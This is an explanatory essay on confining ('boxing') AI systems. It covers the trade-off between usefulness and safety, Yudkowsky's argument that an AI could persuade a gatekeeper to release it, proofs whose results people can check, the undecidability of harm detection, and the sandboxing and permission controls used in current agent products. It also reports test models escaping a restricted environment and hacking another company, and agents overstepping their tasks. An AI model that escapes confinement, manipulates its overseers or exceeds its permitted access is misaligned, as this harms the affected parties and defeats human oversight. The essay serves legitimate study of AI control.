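Mathematical proofs hardly count in GDP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results in OpenAI's papers, though he expects some of the ideas to become useful eventually. Aaronson points out in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people would first have to understand the ideas, unless they left that to AI as well. Understanding them is a bottleneck, because mathematicians can't absorb hundreds of papers as quickly as a model can write them.

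Failure also does unusually little harm in mathematics. OpenAI's model got results on fewer than one in ten of the problems it tried, and the failures used up only computing time. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof that a computer can check, so nobody had to wait for a human referee to check it. An agent in an accounts department that failed at nine out of ten tasks would be useless, because someone would have to find the one it got right.

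The mathematical results are weaker evidence for the power of speed than they first appear. They came from some mixture of faster thinking, many attempts and greater ability, and nobody has separated the effects of the three. Mathematicians had worked on some of these problems for decades, so they probably lacked more than time. A system that thought exactly like one ordinary mathematician, but 1,000 times faster, might have solved far fewer of them.

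If slow adoption is the main reason for the small economic gains, productivity should climb steeply as firms learn to use AI, including in industries that hardly use it now. If the need for physical work and human approval is the main reason, gains in construction, mining and restaurants should stay modest even after those industries adopt AI, at least until robots can do much more of the work.

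## Does cutting the computer off from the world solve the problem?

A program can affect the world only through its channels, however fast it thinks, so an obvious reply to Miles is to close them. Confinement, or boxing, means running an AI on a computer with few or no channels to the outside. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses a broader definition, which covers any measure built into an AI system that keeps it from affecting the world enough to gain a decisive advantage. Both a metal box that blocks radio signals and code that stops the AI from moving physical objects would count. On either definition, confinement comes in degrees, and loosening it usually makes the AI both more useful and more able to do harm.

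### From a sealed room to the open internet

The strictest confinement allows no output. Operators lock the computer in a shielded room and nobody looks at the screen. The AI then has little effect on the world beyond using electricity, but nobody can benefit from it or even study it, because observing an AI means reading some of its output. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". A useful AI also needs information about the world. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) credits Chalmers with the point that an AI completely confined to a virtual world, with no information about ours, could not help with any real problem.

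Operators could loosen this isolation by letting a few people read the AI's answers. It could then produce medical diagnoses, engineering designs and mathematical proofs without a connection to any other machine. But it could still affect the world through its readers, who may act on a bad answer or let the AI talk them into something. Operators can reduce this risk by restricting what an answer can contain. If the AI can only pick one option from a list of 1,000, each answer conveys about ten bits of information, because ten yes-or-no choices can distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities. The AI might pick badly, but it could never suggest anything that people had not written down first. That would rule out most of what people would want from a very intelligent system. It might still not prevent all harm, since *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's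 view that even minimal communication can't fully guarantee safety.

With limited software tools, an AI can also run code, edit a chosen set of files or contact a few approved websites. That is enough for a lot of programming and data analysis. The AI can affect anything those tools reach, often without a person reading each step, and the limits hold only if the software that enforces them works.

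An AI with open internet access can attempt almost any job that people do remotely. It can affect the world through money, people, software and machines, and its operators have to rely on its training and monitoring to prevent harm.

### Safe but useless

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think this trade-off defeats confinement altogether. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* on the book's website, they accept that people could stop an AI from affecting the world, for example by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete. Such an AI would be safe but useless. Developers want a superintelligent AI to cure cancer or invent new technology, and asking it for an invention gives it "an incredibly rich channel of influence".

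In their example, the AI may talk only to a woman called Alice. She wants technology that no human could invent, so she has to carry out many steps she doesn't fully understand. The AI can therefore act in the physical world through her.

Yudkowsky also thinks a sufficiently smart AI could probably manipulate even a very suspicious gatekeeper. He describes winning a $20 bet by playing the AI and persuading someone to let him out. One bet with so little at stake is weak evidence, but the argument about Alice doesn't depend on it. Even if she were immune to persuasion, she could still build something harmful, because following the AI's instructions is the only way to get what she wants.

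This is a good argument that no useful AI is perfectly safe. But Yudkowsky and Soares go further and conclude that once people let the AI affect the world, "you lose the safety in the process". That doesn't follow for every kind of use, because an AI that can affect the world only in limited ways may be able to do some harm but not cause a catastrophe. To reach their conclusion, they also have to assume that the AI is far more intelligent than the people who check its work, and that these people ask it for things they can't understand. Both assumptions are reasonable for the systems they have in mind. But Miles's argument only requires an AI of human-level ability, and neither assumption has to hold for that.

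### An isolated system that designs drugs

Suppose a company runs an AI on a computer with no network connection and asks it for a drug against a particular disease. Staff load chemical and medical data onto the machine. The AI returns a file that describes one molecule and a way to make it. Chemists read the file, make a small amount of the drug and test it in cells and animals. If the drug passes, doctors test it over several years in growing numbers of people.

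The AI still has a route to the world, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. If the drug succeeds, millions of people will swallow a molecule the AI designed. But the route is fairly narrow. Many drug molecules have only a few dozen atoms, and chemists can check that the molecule they made matches the design. They may not know exactly why it works, but that is also true of some drugs already on sale. The tests measure what the molecule does, regardless of who designed it. Early trials usually involve fewer than 100 people, so a drug that quickly made people ill would harm few of them before the company stopped the trial.

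These checks can miss harms when a trial is too small or too short to detect them. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for about five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a trial showed that long-term use raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Nobody intended Vioxx to cause harm, and the same checks would be less reliable against a hostile designer that understood biology much better than the people running them.

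Isolation would also make the AI much less useful to the company. The AI couldn't look up a new paper or run an experiment. If it proposed 10,000 molecules in a day and the laboratory could test 100 a week, the tests would take nearly two years, and most of the advantage of fast thinking would be lost. The company would be tempted to let the AI order chemicals and operate the laboratory's machines itself. That would save time but remove people from the process who might have noticed something wrong.

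Input and output still matter when the computer is isolated, but isolation seems well worth it. It takes away the AI's direct access to money, software and machines, and leaves one route that people watch closely. Isolation would help less if the company asked for a large computer program or a new kind of machine, which might be too complicated for anyone to understand and hard to test on a small scale.

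### Answers that people can check

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97. Formal proofs extend this advantage to much of mathematics. The author writes every step in a precise language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so if the checker works correctly, a hostile AI can't get a false theorem past it. Many of OpenAI's October results came with proofs of this kind, so mathematicians didn't have to trust the model that wrote them.

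People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. A proof that a program never crashes, for example, doesn't show where the program sends its users' data. Nobody could write the full statement for a drug, because nobody has a complete formal description of the human body. A correct answer can also be dangerous in itself, such as a valid proof that a widely used cipher is easy to break. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* uses Bostrom's term "information hazards" for risks like this, which come from spreading true information.

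*On Controllability of AI* reproduces a proof that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. If we add a harmful action to the end of a pure calculation, the combined program does harm only if the calculation finishes. A perfect harm detector could therefore determine whether any given calculation finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every calculation.

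This result is less damaging to confinement than it sounds, because it concerns judging every possible program, which operators don't have to do. They can refuse to run any program they can't show to be safe, although they would then reject many harmless ones.

Limits can lower the risk without guaranteeing safety. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) says nobody could confine a highly capable AI indefinitely, but expects people to benefit from a contained AGI "in a limited capacity", given robust security for the software, hardware and staff. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) recommends containers as a research tool for studying an AI with some protection against leaks, manipulation and cyberattacks. A limit that eventually fails may still give people time to find a problem and turn the system off.

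How much protection a limit gives depends on the AI system it confines. In 2021, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* reported that AIs had sometimes broken a layer of confinement, but never in a way that put people at risk. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had left a restricted environment, reached the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Operators can't simply rely on monitoring instead, because the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

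### What developers do in practice

Yudkowsky and Soares recall that fifteen years ago, sceptics thought nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful AI much freedom. The sceptics were sure developers would keep it in a box and let it talk only to well-trained, suspicious gatekeepers. Yudkowsky and Soares now find that idea "rather quaint", because companies are making every effort to connect their AIs to the internet. They say companies do this because an AI that can read email and use the web earns more, and a company that held back would lose out to a more reckless one.

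The companies' own pages largely support this. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier it would have rejected outright giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It now calls that level of access "routine". Its reason, which resembles the one Yudkowsky and Soares give, is that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, not using them means giving up more.

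Customers' agents also have a lot of access. Anthropic tells users of Cowork, its agent for office work, that the agent can read their files, browse the web, run code and use their apps. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes a browser, added in August 2026, in which Claude can click, type and fill in forms. It shares nothing from the user's own browser unless the user chooses. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* covers similar abilities for agents that its business customers use.

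The companies still restrict these agents, and the restrictions vary by product. The table shows how Anthropic limited three of its products as of May 2026.

| Product | What Claude can reach | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, when running code | A temporary workspace on Anthropic's servers, and services the user connects | No access to files on the user's computer; the workspace lasts for one session |
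| Claude Code, in its sandbox (a restricted area for running software) | Files on the user's computer | Changes files only in the project's workspace; no network access by default |
| Cowork | A folder the user chooses, and services the user connects | Runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the real one; stored passwords stay outside |

Users can relax many of these limits. When a command in Claude Code needs a website that isn't on the approved list, it goes back through the normal permission process, which in the October 2025 version let the user refuse, allow the connection once or allow it permanently. When Claude operates the user's computer, it asks before using each application, and Anthropic blocks some applications by default.

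Employers have more control. On business plans, Anthropic keeps computer use off until an owner turns it on, but by default staff can use a mode that automatically approves Cowork's actions. OpenAI lets administrators set limits that staff cannot relax.

Asking a person for permission is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and that they paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew. The approval rate alone doesn't show that people were careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless, but it does suggest that human approval often doesn't change what the AI does.

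Anthropic responded partly by confining the agent more tightly and having it ask for permission less often. Claude could work freely inside the sandbox, which cut permission requests by 84%. Another mode approves safer actions automatically, but it catches only about 83% of the actions in which Claude oversteps its task. Anthropic therefore argues that training and automatic checks can't replace firm limits on what an agent can reach.

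Customers can get some extra isolation. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a private trial in November that lets companies run agents in their own cloud or on their own premises. This puts the agent inside the customer's security perimeter, but it still does the customer's work, so it is much less isolated than the sealed computer of the old debate.

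Anthropic came closer to the old assumption in April 2026, when it judged that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to release. But it expected that releasing similarly capable models more broadly would become appropriate as safeguards improved and defenders strengthened critical systems, though it accepted that some risk would always remain.
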